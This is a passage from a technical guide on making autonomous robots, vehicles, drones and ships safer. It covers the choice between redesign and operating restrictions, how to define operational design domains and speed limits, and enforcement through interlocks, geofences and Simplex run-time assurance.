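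The review's biggest gap for this question is in administrative controls. It reports an effect from only one study of them, on crime prevention in small liquor stores. It contains almost nothing on rules about when or where people may work, the closest workplace equivalent to a curfew for robots. The review is therefore good evidence that making machines safer works better than instructing workers, but almost no evidence on whether it works better than restricting use.

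### Evidence from hospitals

England's National Health Service has taught its patient safety specialists the hierarchy, as *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes, but hospital staff still tend to choose measures from the bottom of it. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) classified 42 measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned after searching for hazards in their own work. Thirty-five were administrative controls, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution.

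One explanation is that hospitals are bad at reducing risk. Another, which Liberati and colleagues suspect, is that the hierarchy is a poor fit for hospitals. They argue that its categories are coarse, since "training" covers both a slide show and a realistic team simulation, and that it ignores whether the measure suits the hazard. If nurses make a mistake because nobody has taught them a procedure, teaching them may do more than new equipment would. The objections are reasonable, but the researchers did not compare how much harm each of the 42 measures prevented, so their argument rests on other studies and on plausibility.

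Drug prescribing offers a more direct test, because hospital software can either warn a doctor or stop the order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so some overrides were sensible, but a warning that clinicians usually dismiss gives little protection when it is correct.

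A randomised trial in Philadelphia tested a near-block on ordering two drugs that doctors should not normally prescribe together, the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic. The software made it very hard for one group of clinicians to order the second drug, while the other group continued with standard practice. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians dropped the order after 57.2 percent of alerts in the first group and 13.5 percent in the second. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

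HealthITAnalytics reported on a review of other studies of such blocks. In the review, 11 of 15 studies found that blocks improved how staff delivered care, but only half of the studies that looked at patients' health found a benefit. Three of the four studies that compared blocks with milder alerts favoured the blocks.

### How far the evidence carries over

All of this evidence, like the hierarchy's central argument, is about people at work. The argument applies fully to the dispatchers, remote operators and maintenance crews around an autonomous system. But a curfew enforced by the fleet server depends much less on those people, so the poor record of lectures and warnings is no reason to distrust the curfew.

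The good record of engineering controls is weaker evidence for software redesign than it first appears. Most of the successful controls were simple physical measures, such as a sheathed needle or a second pair of gloves. A hospital can see that the old needles are gone, but nobody can check in the same way that an updated vision system recognises every kerb, and a change that helps with kerbs could make the robot worse at recognising puddles. The odds ratio of 0.31 should therefore not be used to forecast the effect of a software redesign. The prescribing trial is a closer match because its control was a software rule, which worked as intended but still delayed treatment that patients needed.

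The distinction between redesign and restricted use is even less clear for AI agents, because a program follows the procedure instead of a person. A program doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, so studies of tired nurses are little help in predicting how often it will comply.

### The case against a fixed ranking

The usual objection to always preferring redesign is that it takes time. Robots that miss kerbs in the dark will keep encountering them until the new sensor is ready, whereas a night ban works the same evening, even if nobody knows why the robots miss kerbs. Robotaxi companies have restricted service after incidents for much the same reason.

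A redesign can also introduce new hazards. The rule about unmeasured edges, for example, can leave a robot standing in a road. The Department of Defense warns that a measure that suits one engineering discipline may create hazards in another. A curfew can also have side effects, such as a rush of trips just before sunset, but the company can lift it in minutes, while reversing a hardware change across a fleet takes much longer.

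A redesign may also miss some causes of accidents. The depth sensor doesn't stop a robot from skidding on wet leaves. A ban on operating on autumn evenings would have prevented some of those accidents even if nobody had thought of leaves, because it prevents every kind of accident that happens during the banned hours. Restrictions are therefore most useful when the company knows little about the hazard.

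Defenders of the ranking can fairly reply that MIL-STD-882E applies its order "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so a company can take other measures while it waits for a redesign. The standard also allows a company to use several measures at once. Dyreborg and colleagues found moderate to strong effects when organisations combined measures, particularly when one of them was an engineering control. The remaining dispute is whether the company should still prefer redesign when a restriction would leave equally little risk. The defenders have the better case for redesign when the restriction depends on people, who must enforce it successfully every night. Their case is weaker when the server enforces the restriction, because the main drawback is then the lost service.

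### Six months of a night ban

An invented example shows how much timing matters. Suppose the delivery company expects ten harmful events a month across its fleet, six of them at night. It can ban night trips at once, and staff will obey the ban 95 percent of the time. That prevents 5.7 of the six night events, leaving a total of 4.3 events a month. It can also order a redesign that takes three months and then removes 80 percent of all events, leaving two a month.

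If the fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a month, 3,000 of them at night, the ban reduces deliveries by 2,850 a month.

| Plan | Events, months 1–3 | Events, months 4–6 | Total events | Deliveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Redesign only | 30 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Night ban only | 12.9 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 17,100 |
| Ban until the redesign arrives | 12.9 | 6 | 18.9 | 8,550 |
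| Ban kept after the redesign | 12.9 | 2.6 | 15.5 | 17,100 |

Once in place, the redesign reduces events to two a month, compared with 4.3 under the ban. Over six months, however, the ban results in fewer events, because 30 occur during the wait for the redesign. Even a perfect redesign would not prevent those 30, which is more than the ban's total for the whole period.

Several changes in the assumptions would put the redesign ahead of the ban, if the company could have only one of them:

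- Staff obey the ban less than two-thirds of the time.
- Fewer than about 4.2 of the ten monthly events happen at night.
- The redesign is ready in less than about 1.7 months.
- The company counts over more than about ten and a half months, by which time the redesign has made up for its late start.

The last of these matters most for a product that will be in service for years. Over two years, the ban alone would leave about 103 events, and the redesign alone would leave 72.

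Keeping the ban until the redesign arrives works better than either measure alone, but only if the redesign is good enough. If the redesign removed less than 57 percent of events, the company would increase events by lifting the ban when it arrived. The same would be true if the redesign removed the promised 80 percent but caused more than 2.3 new events a month through its own faults. Delay does less harm, adding 2.3 events for each extra month with the ban in place and eight without it.

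The figures also depend on how customers respond to the ban. The calculation assumes that cancelled night deliveries are lost. If all those customers ordered for the next afternoon instead, and daytime events rose in proportion to daytime trips, the ban would leave about 5.9 events a month. The six-month total would be 35.6, almost the same as for the redesign alone. In that case, though, the company would only have postponed the deliveries.

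Whether to keep the ban after the redesign depends partly on how many deliveries are lost for each event prevented. In the first three months, the ban prevents one event for every 500 deliveries lost. Once the redesign is in place, it prevents one for every 2,500, because there are fewer night events left to prevent. A company might readily accept losing 500 deliveries to prevent an event, but not 2,500. The decision also depends on when the remaining events happen. Keeping the ban achieves nothing if the redesign has fixed the night problem completely and the two remaining events both happen by day, but it prevents nearly all of them if both happen at night.

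The totals count every event equally, which would be a mistake if night events mostly dent robots and daytime events mostly hurt people. They are also averages, so chance can reverse the ranking in a given period. If events are independent, the redesign alone would record fewer events than the ban alone in slightly under 10% of six-month periods, so one bad half-year under the ban doesn't prove that it was the wrong choice.

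### A decision table

When harm is already happening in conditions that the company can identify, the company should usually restrict use first and redesign afterwards, enforcing the restriction in software if it can do so quickly. When the hazard could arise anywhere, a restriction would have to cover nearly all of the service, so the choice is between redesigning the system and suspending it.

| | Redesign | Restriction enforced by engineering | Restriction enforced by people |
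|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Usually months, including tests | Hours if the control exists already, otherwise weeks | Hours |
| **Reach** | Every place and hour, but only the causes that the change addresses | Every cause, but only in the excluded conditions | The same, minus the lapses |
| **Cost** | Development, testing and refitting, with little lost service afterwards | Lost service for as long as it lasts, plus some software work | Lost service for as long as it lasts, plus supervision |
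| **Dependence on people** | Designers and maintenance crews, but no decision on each trip | Whoever can change or override the settings | Everyone who has to obey, every time |
| **Evidence needed** | Tests showing that it removes the hazard and adds no serious new one | Records showing that harm is concentrated in the excluded conditions, and a test of the block | The same records, and a count of how often people comply |
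| **Best suited to** | Hazards that arise throughout normal use | Hazards tied to conditions that the system can recognise | The first days after a hazard comes to light |

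## Setting the operating envelope

A company that restricts how its system is used has to state the restriction precisely enough for somebody else to check. For delivery robots, "no deliveries in bad weather" is too vague, because two dispatchers could disagree about whether drizzle counts, and an auditor reading the trip logs could not tell who was right. A better rule would forbid robots to start a trip while the depot's rain gauge shows more than 2 millimetres an hour, averaged over ten minutes, and would send robots already on the street to the nearest marked waiting place.

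The longer version gives a quantity, a unit, a boundary, an instrument and a response. It still needs a reason, based on the hazard, for choosing 2 millimetres.

### Conditions, ranges and exclusions

The car industry has the most developed way of writing such limits, based on the operational design domain (ODD). Under J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, an ODD can include limits on weather, place and time of day. It can also require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. For example, an ODD for motorway driving might require a central barrier and exclude roadworks.

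Another standard, ISO 34503, organizes these conditions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives its top-level categories as scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. The standard also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle will meet where its operator wants to use it. If the target domain includes trams and the ODD excludes them, the company has to improve the vehicle or route it around the tram lines.

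The edge of the ODD can depend on one attribute or several combined. ISO 34503 requires a vehicle that reaches the edge to begin a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. To do either, the vehicle must detect that it has reached the edge. For autonomous ships, the UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO) states in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) that an autonomous system should be able to detect whether its current state meets its ODD.

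Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, show how to get from a hazard to measurable attributes. Their system parks a car without a driver, and the hazard is a failure to detect an object such as a pedestrian. They used a fault tree to trace the hazard back to conditions that could contribute to it, then divided each condition into bands:

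| Condition | Measured as | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Centimetres per hour | Light below 0.25, moderate up to 0.77, heavy above |
| Fog | Visibility in metres | Five bands, from 1,610 and over to under 60 |
| Snow | Visibility in kilometres | Light from 1 upwards, moderate from 0.5, heavy below |
| Surrounding light | Lux | Five bands, from sunlight to an overcast night |
| Speed | Kilometres per hour | Low below 31, medium up to 60, high above |

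The bands describe possible conditions, and the developer has to decide which of them to permit, for example by excluding heavy rain and visibility under 60 metres. The developer also needs a rule for conditions missing from the table, such as hail. The cautious rule is that any condition not listed as permitted is outside the ODD.

### Deriving a speed limit

A car must be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. This is the delivery robot's stopping-distance calculation turned around, with the distance known and the speed to be found. If the car travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t*, brakes at a deceleration *a* and detects obstacles at a distance *d*, then

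*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

Suppose that on a dry road the car detects obstacles at 60 metres, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Then *at* is 2, the square root is √484 = 22, and the top speed is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The car travels 10 metres while reacting and 50 metres while braking.

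Suppose rain reduces the detection range to 35 metres and the deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared. The top speed then falls to about 12 metres per second, or 43 kilometres an hour. The shorter range alone would reduce it to 14.9 metres per second and the weaker braking alone to 16.1, so a limit that accounted for only one of them would be too high.

A car that kept to 20 metres per second in that rain would need 90 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle came into range at 35 metres, the car would hit it at 16.6 metres per second, or about 60 kilometres an hour.

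The rain limit is an operational limit, like the delivery robot's walking pace outside schools. The carmaker could instead choose a design constraint, a built-in cap of 12 metres per second in all weather. The cap would need no rain sensor, but it would lower the car's top speed by 40 percent on dry days.

### Margins

The detection range, braking and delay are all estimates. The 60 metres should be the distance at which the car almost always detects the hardest obstacle it has to stop for, such as a child in dark clothing, which is shorter than the average detection distance. If the range and the braking are both 10 percent worse than assumed, and the delay is 0.1 seconds longer, the dry limit falls from 20 to 17.7 metres per second. A 5 percent downhill slope on its own reduces it to 18.8.

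The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. Two such cars meeting head-on in a narrow lane have to share the 60 metres, so each can travel at only 13.6 metres per second.

Engineers should add the safety margin in one place and record its size. Suppose the sensor team quotes a cautious range of 50 metres, the brake team quotes a cautious deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and the person who writes the speed limit takes off another 10 percent, giving 14.3 metres per second. A year later, nobody could tell from that number how much of it was due to physics and how much to caution, which the company will need to know when it considers raising the limit.

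The car also needs time to respond. Slowing gently from 20 to 12 metres per second, at 1 metre per second squared, takes eight seconds and 128 metres. If the car starts to slow only when rain has cut its detection range to 35 metres, it is outside its envelope for those eight seconds. It therefore has to start slowing before it reaches the limit, perhaps when the first drops land on the windscreen. The protective settings in a nuclear plant also act before a limit is reached.

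### Combinations of conditions

Setting a separate range for each parameter can permit dangerous combinations. An ODD that allowed speeds up to 20 metres per second and moderate rain would permit both at once, even if only one at a time were acceptable. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the list of parameters and ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between parameters its ontology. According to the paper, some ranges are fairly evident, but the relations can be almost impossible to define in advance.

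One reason is the number of combinations. The parking system's five conditions, together with two bands for the car's own lights, give 1,350. Some cannot occur. Heavy snow, for example, means visibility under 500 metres, so it cannot coincide with the clearest fog band, which starts at 1,610 metres. But nobody will test all the remaining combinations individually.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance tried to learn the relations from simulated runs using decision trees, which split the data at successive thresholds to produce if-then rules. The rules they printed conflict. Under certain light and visibility conditions, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 kilometres an hour outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 inside it if rain is at or below 1.84. Another pair permits high speed in heavier rain when visibility is at most 2,615 metres but forbids it when visibility is greater.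 Anyone who had calculated the stopping distance would reject that pair. Learned rules can suggest combinations to investigate, but an engineer has to check them against the physics before they become limits.

The company can also split the domain into pieces small enough to analyse. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Koopman and colleagues for "micro-ODDs", in which a car might have one set of driving rules for a long stretch of dry road at 50 kilometres an hour and a slower, more careful set for ice. The dry and wet speed limits above are a simple version with two pieces. This works well for combinations of conditions that somebody has thought of. For the rest, the company can exclude combinations in which several conditions are near their limits at once, such as heavy rain after dark, until it has tested them.

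### Smaller envelopes for degraded systems

An envelope also depends on the state of the machine. Colwell and colleagues, whose work Brettin and colleagues summarise, proposed the restricted operational domain, a subset of the ODD in which a vehicle can still operate after part of it has degraded. Their example is a sensor failure that shortens the detection range. If such a failure halved the range of the car above, its limits would be:

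| | Detection range (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Top speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, all sensors working | 60 | 4 | 20.0 |
| Rain, all sensors working | 35 | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Dry, range halved | 30 | 4 | 13.6 |
| Rain, range halved | 17.5 | 2.5 | 8.2 |

Halving the range reduces the permitted speed by about a third. At 13.6 metres per second the car could finish its trip on a city street, but on a motorway it is a hazard to the lorries behind it, so the restricted domain has to exclude motorways as well as lower the speed. Engineers need to work out these restrictions beforehand for each failure they expect.

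Brettin and colleagues draw the boundary differently for vehicles that a person can drive remotely. In their main example, a self-driving car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who steers it through. If the radio link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and its own software was not designed to handle the roadworks. In earlier simulations of an urban road, several of the same researchers concluded that simply braking in a straight line could be unsafe because of the vehicle behind.

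One proposal is to limit the operational design domain (ODD) for remote driving to places where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the operator or the communication link, using a separate system built for that purpose. This is stricter than restricted operational domains, which let a degraded vehicle continue its trip. The proposal is a concept with a worked example, so it does not show how large such an ODD would be in a real city. The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot, whose remote operator should not guide it anywhere it could not stop safely if the video froze.

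### A drone flight under SORA 2.5

European drone rules use a published set of tables to turn a planned flight into limits and evidence requirements. Flights that are too risky for the lightly regulated "open" category, but not risky enough to need full certification, fall into the "specific" category, and operators need permission for most of them. They usually apply using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Version 2.5 appears in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The decision that introduced this version (EASA, 2025) left the material for the older SORA 2.0 in force.

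The method's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines with a drone 2.5 metres across that can reach 30 metres per second. The drone will fly beyond the pilot's sight, over countryside with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre.

The company starts by drawing the flight and its safety margins on a map. The drone should normally stay within the flight geography. Around that lies a contingency volume, where the crew must bring the drone back or land it. If the drone leaves the contingency volume, the crew must start emergency procedures, and the flight should end within a further strip called the ground risk buffer.

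| Step | What goes in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic ground risk class | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s, fewer than 500 people per km² | 5 |
| Mitigation | Sheltering, low robustness: −1 | 4 |
| Residual air risk class (assumed) | Meetings with crewed aircraft unlikely but possible | b |
| Assurance level (SAIL) | Ground class 4, air class b | III |
| Containment | Sheltering nearby, no more than 50,000 people per km² on average, no crowd over 40,000 within 1 km | Low |

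The ground class depends on the most densely populated part of the flight area and its buffer, so a single village can determine it. The company may subtract a point for sheltering if the drone would probably not break through the roof of an ordinary house and most of the people below are under adequate cover. Each point represents roughly a 90 percent reduction in risk, so to subtract another for flying only at certain hours, the company would have to show that about 90 percent of the people at risk would be elsewhere at those times.

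At the first step, EASA determines the ground class using the highest speed that the drone's designer allows anyone to command, because a drone that is out of control may not keep to the speed planned for the flight. A pilot's promise to stay below 20 metres per second therefore does not change the class.

The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to d, the busiest airspace. Class b requires some means of detecting and avoiding other aircraft when the drone is out of sight, but the equipment can meet a lower standard than in busier airspace.

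The ground and air classes together give the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI, which determines how strong the evidence must be for 17 safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, training and design. One objective is that the environmental conditions for safe flight are "defined and measurable". At level III, this objective requires medium robustness, which generally means that the company must give the authority its evidence rather than only declare compliance. Operating procedures require high robustness at this level, so the authority or a body it appoints must verify them.

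Containment concerns the land beyond the buffer, where the drone might crash if it flew away. The company considers the area the drone could reach in three minutes at full speed, which extends 5.4 kilometres here. Low containment is enough if the average population density in that area does not exceed 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre of the permitted volume. Both conditions become operational limits, and the second requires somebody to check for football matches and concerts before each flight.

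If the company extended the route over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the ground class would rise to 6, or 5 after sheltering, and the assurance level to IV. EASA would then have to verify the drone's design, whereas at level III the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. Staying away from suburbs saves the company an expensive design review and gives it a reason to watch its boundary closely.

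The results depend on the quality of the input data. Census maps can show an industrial estate or a leisure area as empty although it is full of people during the day, and EASA allows authorities to require corrections for this. EASA describes the crowd sizes as rough orders of magnitude. It also warns operators against adding airspace they do not intend to use just to change which land counts as adjacent. SORA 2.5 leaves collisions between two drones to a later revision. Its main strength is that a second person with the same map can repeat the calculation and find a mistake.

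### The envelope of an autonomous ship

In shipping, "operational envelope" means something broader than an ODD. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, describe it as a set of pairs, each consisting of a ship state and an event that can happen in that state. Designers assign every pair to the automation, to a human operator, or to the automation with a human as backup. Anything outside the envelope puts the ship in a fallback state, such as waiting for instructions.

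Fjørtoft and Rødseth include time in the envelope by comparing the longest time an operator might need to understand the situation and respond with the shortest time before the automation must begin its fallback. Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 8 metres per second each. The autonomous one detects the other at 10 kilometres and must begin its fallback by the time they are 3 kilometres apart, which leaves the operator about seven minutes. An operator at the controls but busy with other tasks would respond within two minutes, by the paper's indicative figures, while one asleep elsewhere on board might need up to ten. The encounter is therefore inside the envelope only with the first operator.

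The MASS Code adopts much of this. A ship's envelope has to cover its functions, geographical area, radio coverage, traffic, environmental limits and division of tasks between people and machines, as well as the ODDs of its individual systems. A system that leaves its ODD puts the ship into a degraded state, but the ship may continue if it can stay within the overall envelope. For example, a ship whose camera system cannot cope with fog might carry on using radar, if its designers have shown that radar is enough. If the ship leaves the envelope, it must enter a predefined fallback state. IMO classes a ship as unsafe if it is outside its envelope because of degraded performance and has not entered a fallback state.

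The car industry's operational design domain (ODD) could also record the condition of the machine and the operator, but the ship version makes them harder to leave out. The ship version also takes more work, because every pair of state and event needs an owner.

The code is not yet binding. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships. U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that date and status. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, detecting the edge of the ODD is only a recommendation unless a government makes it compulsory.

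### Human categories and learned systems

All these envelopes use categories that make sense to people, such as rain, fog, darkness and crowds, but a vision system trained on examples may fail for reasons that fit none of them. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that relying too heavily on a human description leads to false confidence. In their example, an image-recognition program labels street art on a building as a bus. No sensible ODD would exclude painted walls, and the weather in the picture has nothing to do with the mistake.

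Ryan and McDermid's more serious example is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test car's automated driving system repeatedly changed its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle and lost track of where she was heading. They conclude that adding detail to the written domain, or training on more data, will at best "plug a few more holes". They would rather examine the trained model to find out where it works, then plan safety measures for where it doesn't. They say they don't know whether this is feasible, and they report no experiment.

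The criticism affects some limits more than others. Wet roads lengthen braking distances whatever software is driving, so that part of the speed limit still holds. The detection range is weaker, because a figure of 60 metres is valid only if detection depends on distance and weather alone. A model might recognise most pedestrians at 80 metres but a pedestrian with a bicycle only at 20. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would then hit that person at about 18 metres per second. The written domain is still useful because it limits what the company needs to test, but it cannot show that the model works everywhere within that domain.

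Christensen and colleagues take a different route and derive the domain from recorded operation. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. A bell-shaped function around the anchor gives nearby conditions a score close to 1 and distant ones a score close to 0. The method then combines the scores from all the anchors:

*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *α*ₙ)

A condition that scores 0.6 from each of two anchors gets a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using recorded conditions they had held back. If engineers know that some conditions are unacceptable, the method narrows the functions around nearby anchors until those conditions score below a chosen maximum.

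The method was tested on data for two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was already known. One part advises pilots to climb or descend, and the other advises them to turn.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of all test conditions inside the true domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of accepted conditions inside the true domain | Over 99% | Over 99% |
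| Share of the true domain's test conditions accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method almost never accepted a condition it should have refused, but it wrongly refused about half of the acceptable ones. The researchers had set the threshold to exclude no more than about 10 percent of conditions like the recorded ones. The method refused far more than that because the records did not cover large parts of the true domain. For a safety limit, wrongly refusing a condition is better than wrongly accepting one, but losing half the permitted conditions would give a company reason to collect more data.

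The new method outperformed a simpler one, the convex hull, which is the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. In a test on the vertical data with one region removed, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of points from that region, while the new method accepted 4.2 percent. Marking the region as unacceptable reduced the new method's figure to 0.55 percent. The method did less well on an artificial domain with five dimensions and sparse data, where the result depended heavily on how wide the functions were. This weakness may matter in practice because real envelopes often have more than five conditions.

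The method finds where the data are dense, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as where the system is safe. If a fleet has often driven too fast in rain but has not yet crashed, fast driving in rain will be inside the domain. They also did not test what happens when conditions change after the data are collected. The method does not resolve Ryan and McDermid's objection either, because people still choose the parameters. If nobody records whether a pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, the envelope cannot include that condition, however much data the fleet collects. A data-derived domain is most useful as a check on a written one, because comparing them shows the company which conditions the experts permit but the fleet has rarely met, and therefore what to test next.

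### Conditions the system cannot sense

Some important conditions are hard to measure in time. A car cannot easily tell how slippery the road ahead is until it brakes. One solution is to use a proxy, such as assuming ice whenever the air is below 3°C. If ice reduces the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared and the detection range stays at 60 metres, the speed limit becomes 10.5 metres per second. The car then drives slower than necessary on every cold, dry morning, and the proxy still misses a shaded bridge that is frozen when the air is at 4°C. A higher threshold would miss less ice but slow the car on more dry roads, and a lower one would do the opposite.

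Outside information can help, as with the drone operator's check for large events. Road authorities publish ice warnings, and a fleet can share reports of skidding wheels. The written limit must also cover missing information. If the ice report is more than an hour old, the car should drive as though there were ice. Without such a rule, a failed data connection looks the same as good weather. Measuring conditions is harder for AI agents that act in software, since many relevant conditions, such as whether a document contains hidden instructions, have no unit or gauge.

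If no sensor, proxy or outside report is good enough, the system has to assume the worst value all the time. A car that could not tell a wet road from a dry one would have to stay at 12 metres per second in all weather, which would turn its operational limit into a design constraint.

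## Building limits into the system

A top speed of 12 metres per second protects people only if something keeps the car from exceeding it. In engineered enforcement, a mechanism does this. It may be as simple as a switch or as complex as a program that overrides another program. The mechanism must detect in time that the system is about to break the limit, and its response must not create a worse danger.

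### Interlocks and speed governors

An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift that cannot move while its doors are open, and whose doors cannot open while it is moving.

A factory robot's cage has a switch on its gate. Opening the gate breaks a circuit, which cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. Closing the gate does not restart the robot, because somebody may still be inside. A worker must first press a reset button from a place where the whole cage is in view. The circuit bypasses the robot's software, so a software bug cannot disable it, and engineers wire it so that a cut cable also stops the robot.

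A speed governor compares the machine's speed with a set maximum, and cuts the power or applies the brake when the machine reaches it. A simpler version only caps the commanded speed. If the delivery robot's limit is 1.5 metres per second and its software commands 2, the motors receive a command for 1.5. The robot may still roll faster than that down a steep hill, so a dependable governor measures the actual speed and can apply the brake.

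ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot cells, has separate clauses on speed monitoring and restart interlocks. It also has clauses on muting and overriding protective devices, because factories sometimes need to suspend a safeguard. For instance, they may need to let a pallet through a light barrier, but every such exception also creates a way to bypass the limit.

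### The distance between a person and a robot arm

A cage keeps people away from a robot even when it is standing still. Speed and separation monitoring lets them come closer. A laser scanner or camera measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops early enough to be at rest before that person could reach it. The method comes from an ISO technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The smallest permitted distance is

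*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *T*ᵣ the reaction time, *T*ₛ the stopping time and *B* the robot's braking distance. *C* allows for measurement error and for intrusion, which is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second:

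| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot moves while reacting | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot moves while braking | | 0.15 |
| Intrusion and measurement error | | 0.20 |
| **Total** | | **1.09** |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance, so even a short delay adds noticeably to it. Another tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. With the same brakes, halving the robot's speed reduces the distance to 0.69 metres, and doubling it increases the distance to 2.12 metres. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need 1.65 metres. If they started 1.09 metres away, they would reach the robot before it stopped.

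Engineers also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed allowed at the current distance, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). With the figures above, the robot may move at 0.65 metres per second when the person is 0.8 metres away and must stand still when they are within 0.36 metres. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) follow a simpler rule. The robot runs at full speed until a person enters an outer warning field, slows steadily as they cross it, and stops when they reach the inner protective field.

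According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 covers the method in section 5.14.5 and puts the formulas in Annex L. That annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it. Engineers still cite ISO/TS 15066, and ISO (2025) still lists it as a complement on its page for the new edition.

### Geofences

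A geofence requires a similar calculation, but the drone must stop before a line on a map instead of a person. The software calculates how fast the drone is approaching the boundary and brakes while there is still room to stop. At 100 kilometres per hour, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, a delay of half a second and a position error of 5 metres, the drone has to start braking about 96 metres before the line. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes outdoor tests in which a quadcopter stopped from more than 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a vertical geofence.

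An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away from a boundary. In a level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the radius is *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at the boundary must start its turn at least that far from it, plus the distance the jet covers while rolling into the bank.

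If the satellite signal drifts or the stored map is out of date, a drone can cross the real boundary while its geofence appears to be working. Designers also have to decide in advance whether the drone should hover, land or try to fly home if it loses the signal altogether, and none of these is right everywhere.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Interlocks, governors and geofences each depend on a few measurements, but a neural network that drives a car can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. Run-time assurance limits what such a controller can do, even if nobody understands its inner workings. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and Sha described the idea in 2001 as using "simplicity to control complexity".

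A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches control between them. On the delivery robot, a neural network might steer along the pavement, with a backup that can only brake.

The monitor's decision rests on two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that meets the limit at this moment, which for the robot means *d* ≥ 0, where *d* is its distance from an edge. That is not enough, because a robot 10 centimetres from the edge at full speed has not fallen yet but can no longer avoid it. The safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the system within the constraint set from then on. For a robot moving at speed *v* and braking at *a*, it is

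*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared needs at least 0.75 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while reacting.

The switching rule runs many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce one time step later.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through.
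4. If it is not, the backup's command replaces it.

As long as the model of its motion and brakes is correct, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there after every step, whichever command it receives and however bad the complex controller is.

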